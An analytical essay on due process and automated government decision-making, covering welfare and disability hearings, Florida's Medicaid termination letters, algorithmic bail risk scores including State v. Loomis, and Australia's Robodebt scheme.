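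The city had argued that stopping payments at once saves money on people who aren't eligible, few of whom ask for a hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It found that these interests were "not overriding in the welfare context", and added that prompt hearings and skilful use of staff would reduce the expense. But it did not require the city to provide a lawyer, compile a complete record or write a full opinion, partly because some welfare departments had very heavy caseloads. So although the claimants won, cost still affected the kind of hearing they received.

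Justice Hugo Black dissented. More than nine million Americans were receiving public assistance, and he thought nothing in the Constitution required the government to keep paying people its officials believed were ineligible. He also objected to the majority's method of weighing the recipient's interest against the government's, because with such a method, he wrote, "there is nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be."

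### The father whom Illinois presumed unfit

Peter Stanley lived on and off with Joan Stanley for 18 years, and they had three children but never married. When she died, Illinois declared the children wards of the state and placed them with guardians. The state would have had to prove neglect to take children from a married father, but to take Stanley's it only had to prove that he had not been married to their mother.

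In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Stanley, an unmarried father, was entitled to a hearing on his fitness as a parent. Illinois argued that most unmarried fathers were neglectful. The Court replied that this might be true, even of Stanley, but that the state had to find out whether it was true of him. It acknowledged that "procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination", but wrote that "the Constitution recognizes higher values than speed and efficiency."

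This is the clearest statement by an American court that a right can outweigh efficiency, but the ruling is narrower than the sentence suggests. Just before that sentence, the Court called prompt procedures a proper state interest. In a footnote, it judged that the extra hearings would cost very little, because fathers who didn't care about their children would not ask for one, and Illinois would eventually have to give the others a hearing in custody or adoption proceedings anyway. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether the right would still prevail if hearings were expensive.

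The Illinois rule resembled a crude automated decision. It derived one result from one fact, and nobody had to consider what sort of father Stanley was. The Court objected mainly that the rule excluded the question the state claimed to care about. That objection would apply to a machine that judged parents by marital status alone, but much less to one that examined the evidence about each parent. Chief Justice Warren Burger, in dissent, thought that Illinois could rely on a generalisation about unmarried fathers without tailoring its law to an unusual one.

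### George Eldridge's disability benefits

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that his condition had not improved. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote that he no longer appeared to be disabled and offered him time to send more evidence. He answered that the agency already had enough. His benefits ended that July.

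Eldridge could have a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes inside the agency, but only after his payments stopped. The wait from cutoff to ruling was more than a year. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that the Constitution did not require an earlier hearing.

Justice Lewis Powell set out three factors that courts still use. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of an additional or substitute safeguard. The third is the government's interest, including the money and administrative work the safeguard would require.

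Powell reasoned that Eldridge's interest was limited to avoiding an interruption in payments, because anyone who won at the later hearing would receive full back pay. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and people who lost them might qualify for other help. He thought a hearing would do little to reduce the risk of error, because these decisions relied mostly on medical reports, and doctors generally express themselves well in writing. He wrote that due process rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions."

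The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, and their figures for reversals ranged from 58.6% to 3.3%. The 58.6% figure covered only people who had lost a first review and appealed again. The 3.3% figure covered everyone whose benefits the agency had refused or ended, but left out mistakes corrected at the first review, which usually took about two months. Both figures included only mistakes that someone appealed, so a wrongful cutoff counted as a correct decision in the lower figure if the person gave up.

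Powell expected almost everyone to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it took place. He didn't estimate the cost, because the parties' figures varied widely, but said it "would not be insubstantial." He wrote that cost alone was "not a controlling weight" but that a court had to consider it, partly because a program's funds are limited and money spent on protecting the undeserving may "come out of the pockets of the deserving."

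Brennan, now in dissent, called the majority's view of the harm speculative. Back pay a year later would not have prevented the foreclosure on the Eldridges' home or the repossession of their furniture, which left parents and children sleeping in one bed.

*Mathews* left *Goldberg* in force for welfare recipients. Resnik, in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, says the Court began in *Mathews* to cut back on ideas it had partly adopted from Charles Reich, a legal scholar who argued that public benefits deserve protection like other property. Black's complaint that the Court could strike the balance differently in later cases had proved accurate within six years. The two cases can still be reconciled, because in both the Court weighed the cost of a hearing against the harm of a mistake, and it thought a mistake would do more harm to someone on welfare than to someone on disability benefits.

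### The balance as a sum

Powell wrote that at some point the cost of a further safeguard may outweigh its benefit to the claimant and to society. On a cost-benefit reading, this means that the government owes someone a safeguard when the mistakes it prevents are worth more than it costs. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *q* the share of those mistakes that a hearing corrects, *L* the loss from each mistake and *C* the cost of one hearing. A hearing is then due when:

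*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a machine ends the benefits of 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly, and each wrongful termination costs the person $6,000. A hearing costs $400 and corrects half of the mistakes that reach it. If everyone has a hearing, the average hearing prevents 0.08 × 0.5 × $6,000, or $240 of loss, which is less than it costs. Now suppose only those who ask receive a hearing, and 1,500 people ask, including 600 of the 800 wrongly cut off. Then 40% of the people heard were wrongly cut off, and the average hearing prevents $1,200 of loss.

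| | Hearings for everyone | Hearings on request |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings held | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Cost of hearings | $4 million | $0.6 million |
| Mistakes corrected | 400 | 300 |
| Loss prevented | $2.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Loss prevented minus cost | –$1.6 million | $1.2 million |
| People still wrongly cut off | 400 | 500 |

Under these assumptions, cost rules out giving everyone a hearing, but not a right to a hearing on request. A hearing costs $400 and saves an average of $3,000 for someone with a good case, so hearings are worth the cost when more than 13.3% of the people waiting for one have been wrongly cut off.

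The favourable result depends on people with good cases being more likely to ask for a hearing. If the 1,500 were a random selection, only 120 of them would have a good case, and the hearings would cost $600,000 to prevent $360,000 of loss. People can judge whether they have a good case only if they understand why the agency cut them off.

Hearings on request also do not help the 200 people whom the machine wrongly cut off and who never asked for one. Giving a hearing to all 8,500 people who didn't ask would cost $3.4 million and correct 100 mistakes, or $34,000 for each $6,000 loss. On the cost-benefit reading, the agency should not give them hearings, although some of them may have been too ill or discouraged to write.

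The table also omits whether payments continue until the hearing, the issue on which *Goldberg* and *Mathews* differed. If they do, and each of the 900 ineligible people who ask receives an extra $1,000 while waiting, the total cost rises from $0.6 million to $1.5 million, still less than the $1.8 million of loss prevented. But if continued payments lead all 10,000 people to ask, as Powell feared, the 9,200 ineligible ones receive an extra $9.2 million. Cutting the wait from four weeks to one would reduce the extra payment per person from $1,000 to $250. Speed therefore also supports the claimant's side of the argument, provided the hearing itself becomes faster.

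### What the sum leaves out

The figures in the table already contain a moral judgment. When the agency wrongly withholds $6,000 from someone, the treasury keeps it, so the total amount of money is unchanged. Her loss counts as a loss to society only if we accept one of two premises that can't be derived from the arithmetic: that the money does more good in her hands than in the treasury's, or that taking what belongs to her is bad in itself.

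Soon after the ruling, Mashaw made a broader criticism in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*. He argued that the test emphasised technique at the expense of value, and that the Court should have considered the different theories of value behind due process. Preventing mistakes is only one reason to hear someone, and the test leaves out process values such as dignity and participation. In the example, 900 of the 1,500 people who ask for a hearing are not eligible. On the cost-benefit reading, their hearings are only a $360,000 expense, even if they leave understanding the decision and satisfied that someone listened.

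A defender of balancing could count being heard as a benefit. Universal hearings would then break even if being heard were worth an average of $160 to each of the 10,000 people, which isn't absurd for someone who is losing her income. But if it were worth exactly $160 to her, the agency could pay her $160 instead of holding a hearing and she would have no complaint. Many people would think she still had one, because she wanted an answer from the state. A price may therefore represent the value of participation only roughly, if at all.

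The best defence of balancing is that nobody can avoid it for long. Even Brennan had to decide in *Goldberg* that recipients could do without a publicly funded lawyer and a full written record. A court that never considered cost could not explain why the procedure should stop there. The $3.4 million for hearings that nobody requested would also pay a $6,000 benefit to more than 560 people. If the program has a fixed budget, those people may lose their benefits to fund the hearings.

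This seems right about how many hearings to hold and how elaborate to make them, but it is a less convincing reason to deny someone any chance to reply. A short explanation and a conversation with someone who can correct the file may provide much of the respect Mashaw is concerned with, at a small fraction of the cost of a trial. The objection from dignity is therefore strongest where the balance would leave a person with no chance to reply.

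### When the first decision costs almost nothing

Automation makes a hearing look more expensive next to the decision it reviews. Suppose the agency finds the 10,000 people by checking 200,000 files. This costs $4 million if officials do it at $20 a file, but $20,000 if a machine does it at ten cents a file. A $400 hearing used to cost as much as 20 checks, and now it costs as much as 4,000. A budget officer who compares the two costs may well think the hearing has become an extravagance.

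But the hearing still costs $400, and the agency has saved $3.98 million, enough for 9,950 hearings. Automation makes hearings relatively more expensive but also easier to afford. The agency may have better uses for the money, but it would struggle to claim that it cannot pay for hearings.

Under *Mathews*, a court weighs the cost of a hearing against the mistakes it would correct. Neither the ratio nor the saving is part of that comparison, which depends on how often the machine is wrong and how many of its mistakes a person would notice. The case for a hearing is weaker if the machine makes fewer mistakes than officials did and stronger if it makes more, so on this reading the accuracy gap matters most. If the agency runs more checks because they are cheap, the total cost of hearings rises, but each hearing is worth as much as before.

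AI could reduce the cost of the hearing itself by organising the evidence and drafting the ruling, as Nevada's tool does. In the example, hearings for everyone would be worth holding if each cost less than $240. But Powell's second factor includes substitute safeguards, and a second machine could be one. If an automated check cost $1 a file and found 30% of the mistakes, it would cost $10,000 and prevent $1.44 million of loss. No hearing could prevent as much loss per dollar. The agency could still offer hearings to people who disagreed with the second result, but the test gives no reason to prefer a human safeguard unless a person would catch mistakes that the machine missed. Huq's preference for testing the whole system is most persuasive where a machine applies one wrong rule to everyone, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

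A machine could address some of the concerns in *Goldberg* more easily now than in 1970. The Court required that recipients be allowed to speak partly because many could not write effectively. Current AI systems can record a spoken account, ask follow-up questions and respond to the answers. Cross-examination is harder to replace. The Court held that the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. When that evidence is a score from a private company's proprietary program, the person may have no witness to question and no way to check the score.

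A similar problem arose in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district used a private company's model to score teachers by their students' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The teachers could not examine the formula. In 2017 a federal court allowed their due process claim to proceed, and the parties later settled. Criminal defendants have made related complaints about risk scores, as in *State v. Loomis*.

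Legal scholars have asked whether the old balance still holds for welfare. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that technology has let agencies cut off benefits through automated eligibility decisions that recipients struggle to challenge, while cuts to legal aid have made it harder to find a lawyer. It concludes that courts may need to reweigh the three factors. Parkin (2019), in *Dialogic Due Process*, adds that the modern test creates significant evidentiary hurdles for people who sue. This is a serious difficulty with the second factor, because a claimant usually knows only about the mistake in her own case, while the agency holds the records that would show how often its system is wrong.

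### Florida's termination letters

The most important recent ruling on automated benefit cuts concerns an old mainframe computer used by Florida for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans on low incomes. In its *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026), the State of Florida said that the same mainframe had determined eligibility and produced termination letters for 35 years. After the COVID-19 emergency ended, Florida began removing people whom it considered ineligible. The National Health Law Program, one of the organisations representing the claimants, reports in *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida* that the state sent termination letters to more than 182,000 people in three months.

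Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled on 6 January 2026 that the letters violated due process (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law*, 2026). *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) quotes her finding that they "border on the incomprehensible." WLRN (2026) reported that she ordered new letters for roughly 500,000 people that state unambiguously whose coverage was ending and the financial reasons.

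Florida had known about the problem for years and had cited the cost and complexity of changing its computer system, according to the National Health Law Program's *Major Medicaid Victory in Florida*. In April the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the order. Florida then had until 1 May to send corrected letters to people without coverage or reinstate them, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026). In July, Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* that the change had taken only months. This is a reason for courts to ask for evidence when an agency says a safeguard is impractical, although it doesn't show that the work was cheap.

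On appeal, the State of Florida's *Initial Brief* (2026) objected that the judge had followed rulings from other regions based on *Mathews*. This is surprising, because the *Mathews* test includes costs and the state's costs were high. Florida preferred *Mullane*, a 1950 case under which a notice must be reasonably calculated to inform the people it concerns. The claimants replied in the Florida Health Justice Project's *Answer Brief* (2026) that the judge had applied *Mullane*, as *Goldberg* had clarified it, and had not imported a stricter standard. Florida evidently feared that weighing costs against benefits would require more of it, which is plausible for a safeguard as cheap as a better letter.

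The Eleventh Circuit upheld the ruling against Florida's Medicaid termination notices on 4 November. The judges found that families could not tell from the notices whose coverage was ending, or why (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*).

In the earlier example, a letter like that would keep people from judging whether their case merits a hearing. Suppose a clearer letter costs an extra $10 for each of the 10,000 people and leads 100 of the 200 people with good cases who had not asked for a hearing to ask for one. The letters cost $100,000 and the extra hearings $40,000. Half of the 100 get their benefits back, which prevents $300,000 of loss. Some of the 900 ineligible people may also see that the reason given is correct and decide not to ask, which saves the agency $400 per person.

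The Florida injunction requires the state to explain whose coverage will end and why before it ends anyone's, but the claimants did not win a right to have a person decide their cases. A modern machine could write these explanations well for a few cents a letter.

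## Bail decisions and the claim that machines predict better

After the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge soon decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release defendants on their own recognisance, a promise to return to court, or demand cash bail, a deposit they may lose if they don't return. Defendants who can't raise the money wait in jail, although no court has convicted them. The judge's decision depends largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

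The best-known argument for using machines in bail decisions is that they predict better than judges. This argument doesn't depend on the machine being fast or cheap. It also includes savings, which come from jailing fewer people. If a night in jail costs a county $150 and each stay lasts 20 nights, jailing 100 fewer people saves $300,000, even if the machine costs as much to run as the judge it replaces.

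### A simulation with New York's records

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on the records of past defendants in New York City. The program estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date, because state law required judges to consider that risk when setting bail. In the main results, "crime" therefore means missing a court date.

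Researchers can only see what released defendants did. If a judge jailed someone whom the machine would have freed, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this problem partly by using the more or less random assignment of cases, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge jails 200 and frees 800, of whom 120 miss court. The strict judge jails 300 and frees 700, of whom 98 miss court. The researchers take the 800 people the lenient judge freed and have the machine pick the 100 riskiest. If 45 of those 100 missed court, jailing them would have left 75 missed dates. The machine would then have matched the strict judge's jailing rate with 23% fewer missed dates. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, because all 800 people were freed.

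In one simulation, the machine reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether judges might have other aims, such as preventing violence or treating races equally. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the machine could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

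These results are still hypothetical. A machine that replaced judges would free some people whom the judges had jailed, and the researchers could only estimate how those people would have behaved. Judges may also have learned things in the courtroom that the records leave out. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalyzed the New York data using a method that the economist Ashesh Rambachan designed for this problem. The method tests whether judges' decisions are consistent with accurate predictions, allowing for their own priorities and for information missing from the data. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This claim is more modest than a 41.9% cut in jailing, but it is harder to dismiss because the method allows for what judges know and the data omit.

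### What happens when judges see a score

Huq cites the New York study as evidence that machines can do better than people, but adds in a footnote that the example is ambiguous. The benefit depends on how the rest of the criminal justice system responds to a more accurate tool, and he doubts that officials will necessarily use their powers less often or more wisely. In most places the judge is the first official to respond to the score, and is free to ignore it.

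The most thorough test of this took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. It used the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that age is the only demographic factor, and that race and gender are not counted. Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival and calculated a score for each. The court commissioners who decided bail saw the score, and a recommendation derived from it, only when the case number was even.

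*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores did affect the commissioners' decisions. Among defendants who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, commissioners released 58% without payment when they had no score, and 45% when they had one. But 28% of defendants in the group with scores were later accused of a new offence, against 27% in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

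Griffin and colleagues offer two probable explanations. The score may have been poor at telling high risks from low ones in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to put up a small amount of cash. Better predictions can't do much good if the decision they inform has so little effect. This second explanation doesn't undermine the New York simulation in the same way, because it concerns bail as a deterrent, and someone in jail can't skip court.

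Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the same trial to examine how the score would have performed with no human involved. Following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed. The human decisions were preferable if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the score alone was not shown to be better at any ratio they tried.

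Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the facts behind the score. A stronger model might use those facts better, but it would still have only a dozen of them.

The Dane County tool is also much cruder than the New York program, so its poor performance doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues. But it does mean that "machines predict better" is a claim about a particular tool in a particular place, compared with particular judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns cases from the trial to simulated judges with various biases, to see how much the measured effect of the score would change.

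In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same assessment in four counties, with 9,855 cases. Without the score, judges demanded cash bail where the tool would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. With it, the figure was 46.1%. The score therefore moved some judges towards release, but of the people whose score favoured release, about 72% still faced cash bail when the judge saw the score, compared with about 80% when the judge didn't.

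Imai and colleagues think risk scores measure the wrong thing. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court if released without cash bail, and so get the same score. Cash bail would reduce the chance to 10% for the first but not change it for the second. A judge needs to know how each option would change the defendant's behavior, and how bad it is to burden someone who would have come back anyway. In the Utah data, the more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better the decisions made with the score look.

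In New York City, a local criminal justice agency, CJA, now runs an assessment tool before a defendant's first hearing. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognisance for 88% of defendants. When it did so, judges agreed in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent ones. In violent felony cases with a recommendation for release, judges released 43% of white defendants but only 26% of Black defendants. Adjusting for other differences between the cases reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to nine.

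Goh and colleagues argue that judges give too much weight to old warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which the tool has already counted. As evidence that the tool works, they note that 90% of the people it recommended for release, and whom judges released, attended every court date. This is good evidence about those people but weaker evidence about the people judges detained, who may have been worse risks. The study also doesn't show whether the judges looked at the recommendations.

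Following the machine would therefore mean releasing more defendants in Utah and New York, and fewer in Dane County. Huq's caution looks right so far. Giving judges a score has shifted their decisions by only a few percentage points, and no court has come close to the simulation's 41.9% this way.

### The forty people who lose by the change

Suppose, all the same, that a machine could deliver the full gain. Judges would jail 300 of 1,000 defendants, and the machine would jail 174, with no increase in crime. The machine would jail some people whom the judges would have freed. Suppose they make up 40 of the 174.

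| | Machine jails | Machine frees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges jail | 134 | 166 | 300 |
| Judges free | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Total | 174 | 826 | 1,000 |

In all, 126 more people wait for trial at home. In the benefit appeals, a claimant could argue that her right should not give way to saving officials' time. The 40 cannot argue this, because the gain here is also liberty, and it goes to people no court has convicted.

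The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer, because the same person suffers and benefits. But the 40 and the 166 are different people, and someone in jail gains nothing from a stranger's release. Each of the 166 can make the same objection to the judges' decisions. If every claim is equally strong, many philosophers would say that the claims of the larger group should prevail, though some, such as John Taurek, have denied that numbers matter in this way.

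But the comparison with the 166 is misleading, because the county could free them without jailing the 40. If it freed both groups, it could no longer promise that crime wouldn't increase. If half of the 40 would miss court, freeing them means 20 extra missed dates, or an average of half a missed date for each of the 40.

The county has to weigh half a missed court date against a man's weeks in jail. If half a missed date is enough to justify holding him, the judge's leniency would have been luck, and he has no right to it. If it is not enough, the freedom of 166 other people doesn't justify holding him either, because the total gain is a strong reason to free them but not a reason to jail anyone.

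A county might answer that the public will accept more releases only if crime stays level, so in practice it can't release the 166 without jailing the 40. That may well be true politically, but it also brings the 40 closer to being people whom the state uses for the benefit of others. Huq mentions a related ruling from 2006, in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, because this treated people as objects and took away their rights. The 40 are in a weaker position than the passengers, who threatened nobody, because they would be jailed for something they themselves may do, although half of them wouldn't do it.

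Another defence of the machine is based on people's chances before anyone is arrested. A person who knows only that she might be one of the 1,000 has a 30% chance of jail under the judges and a 17.4% chance under the machine, so she should choose the machine. If she turns out to be unlucky, she still chose the option with better odds.

This is persuasive for someone who knows nothing else about herself, but people know their own age and record, and the machine uses both. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are under 21, and that judges would jail 25 of them and the machine 40. A 19-year-old's chance of jail rises from 25% to 40%, while the chance for people 21 and over falls from about 31% to 15%. The machine is a worse bet for him, and he has reason to ask whether his youth should count so heavily against him.

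Huq points out that a bail tool generally can't equalise every measure of wrongful suspicion across racial groups at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 40 in the first and 20 in the second would miss court. The tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 60% of those flagged would have missed court, so a flag is equally reliable in each. But among the people who would have come back, the tool has flagged 20 of 60 in the first group (33%) and 8 of 80 in the second (10%). Judges can produce the same gap, but jailing fewer people overall doesn't remove it.

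### Evidence about people like him

The man in the cell may instead complain that the machine jailed him because of what other people did. He has never missed a court date, but people of his age with similar records often have.

Courts have sometimes taken this kind of objection seriously. Huq cites *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a Massachusetts court refused to hold a bus company liable on "mathematical chances" alone. A bus had forced a driver off the road at night, and the main evidence against the company was that it held the only licence for a route along that street. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a finding of liability needs individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. A witness who saw the company's name on the bus would have provided such evidence, because the bus would have caused her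 to see the name.

The objection is harder to apply to bail, because the missed court date hasn't happened yet and so can't have caused anything a witness saw. The closest thing to individual evidence is evidence of the defendant's plans, such as a one-way plane ticket or a remark to a cellmate, and most cases have none. A judge who expects a man with no fixed address to disappear is also reasoning from other people's behaviour, but from a smaller and unrecorded sample. If Goh and colleagues are right, judges in New York draw this inference from housing more readily than the facts support.

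If it is wrong to jail someone on a generalisation, it is wrong whether a judge or a program applies it. This view is therefore no reason to prefer the judge, and people who hold it should object to most detention before trial, as some do.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has a less demanding account, which Huq also draws on. To treat someone as an individual is to consider all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. The nine-factor score falls well short of this standard because it records that a man missed court in March but not that he was in hospital. A judge who asks him why he missed court treats him more as an individual than the score does.

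A judge can consider a defendant's explanation only if the procedure lets the defendant give one. In the Utah counties, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant or a lawyer. They read the charges, an officer's paragraph or two about the arrest and whatever record they chose to look up. A human decided the case, but a defendant who had missed a court date because he was in the hospital had no chance to say so. A current language model could interview every defendant about missed dates and check the answers against hospital records. That would treat defendants more individually than those judges did. The defendant has reason to want his explanation considered, whether by a person or a machine.

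### *State v. Loomis* and the determinative factor

The leading American ruling on these scores also comes from Wisconsin. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a private company's program. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how it calculated the score. He argued that this violated due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using such scores but set limits. In a passage that Huq quotes, the court held that a score "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

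*Loomis* concerned sentencing, but Huq takes it to require that a human judge take part in bail decisions too. The court didn't need to find that judges predict better than the program. Its rule would bind a judge even if the program were much more accurate, so it is closer to a right to a human decision than to a rule about evidence.

It is less clear what the rule forbids. In one sense, a factor determines a decision if the decision would have been different without it, and by that test scores determined some outcomes in Dane County. For roughly 13 in every 100 defendants who scored five for new crime, the score made the difference between a promise and a demand for cash, although a commissioner had considered each case and could have ignored the score. If *Loomis* prohibits this for sentencing, a judge can hardly use a score at all, since a score that never changes a decision is useless.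 If it prohibits only decisions based solely on the score, a judge can comply by mentioning a few other facts.

A rule that keeps the judge in charge also harms some defendants, who are easy to overlook. In the example, it returns the 40 to a judge who is lenient with them, but it also returns the 166 to a judge who would jail them. Most of the people whose treatment would change would therefore do better to ask for the machine. A right to a human decision is worth having only for a defendant who expects the human to be kinder, or at least to listen.

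A county could let the machine's recommendation settle a case when it favours release, but require a judge to agree before anyone goes to jail. If the judges decided as before, 134 people would be in jail instead of 300, with the 20 extra missed court dates. At ten minutes a case, the judges would spend 29 hours on the 174 people the machine recommended holding, compared with 167 hours on all 1,000. The machine's greater efficiency would bring some benefit, and everyone would still get a hearing before losing their liberty.

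Such a rule would have the most effect in places like Utah and New York, where judges often demand money or impose conditions after a recommendation for release. It might conflict with the wording of *Loomis*, which covers any decision about whether an offender can live safely in the community, including a decision in his favour. It would also depend on judges being willing to free someone the machine had marked as a risk, and the Dane County commissioners became less willing to do that once they could see the score.

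## Robodebt and decisions made in bulk

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through a program called Centrelink, removed human review from most of its debt collection. It automated the work of finding people it might have overpaid and demanding the money back. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran until November 2019. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion (in Australian dollars) from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it.

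### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Each year it found roughly 300,000 discrepancies between what people had declared and what their employers had reported, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Staff investigated only the riskiest cases, about 20,000 of them, because checking the rest by hand would have cost too much.

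*Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, describes those manual checks. A compliance officer first asked the person for payslips. If the payslips didn't settle the matter, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could estimate someone's pay from an annual total only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

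The automated system sent letters asking people to explain the discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, or left gaps, it estimated their income from the tax record and calculated a debt. In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in the 2016–17 financial year, about 39 times the previous number. Not every letter led to a debt, but the system issued debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016.

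### A year's pay divided by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax record often gave only a total for the year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns $13,000 between July and December, or $1,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. Her job then ends. From January to June she earns nothing and receives the $500 a fortnight in benefits that she is entitled to. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, so she appears to have earned $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been entitled to only $300 a fortnight. She receives a demand for $200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,600, although she owes nothing. A 10% "recovery fee",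 which the system added automatically in some cases, would bring the demand to $2,860.

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If the woman had claimed all year and reported her pay correctly, she would have received $50 a fortnight while working and $500 afterwards, or $7,150 in total. Averaging would put her entitlement at $7,800. The method is most dangerous for people who claim only when out of work, as they are supposed to. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that it is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

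Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who said he had claimed benefits only in periods when he had no work. He confirmed the annual earnings figure online because it was correct, not realising that doing so could create a false debt. The system averaged the figure and produced a debt of $3,777.43, which fell to zero once he supplied more detail about his earnings.

### Who had to prove the debt

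Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes how Robodebt reversed this. The department pointed to a discrepancy, and the recipient had to show that it didn't amount to an overpayment. Its letters asked about pay from as long as five or six years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department could still compel employers to produce payroll records but had stopped doing so, and recipients had no such power.

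Ms H, another person in Glenn's report, said she had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there all year. She sent in bank statements and an employment contract. She couldn't get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. She said an officer told her there was nothing she could do without them. Her debt of $5,874.53 eventually fell to zero.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of its overview. Most people never disputed the claims against them. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before, and staff kept the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, the department had used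 averaged earnings to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### The courts, the Royal Commission and compensation

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it. In November 2019 the Federal Court ruled in *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. As Carney explains, an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the decision to demand the money was legally "irrational".

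The government settled a class action for about $112 million in 2021. In July 2023, the Royal Commission reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Commission also criticised the automation itself, finding that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

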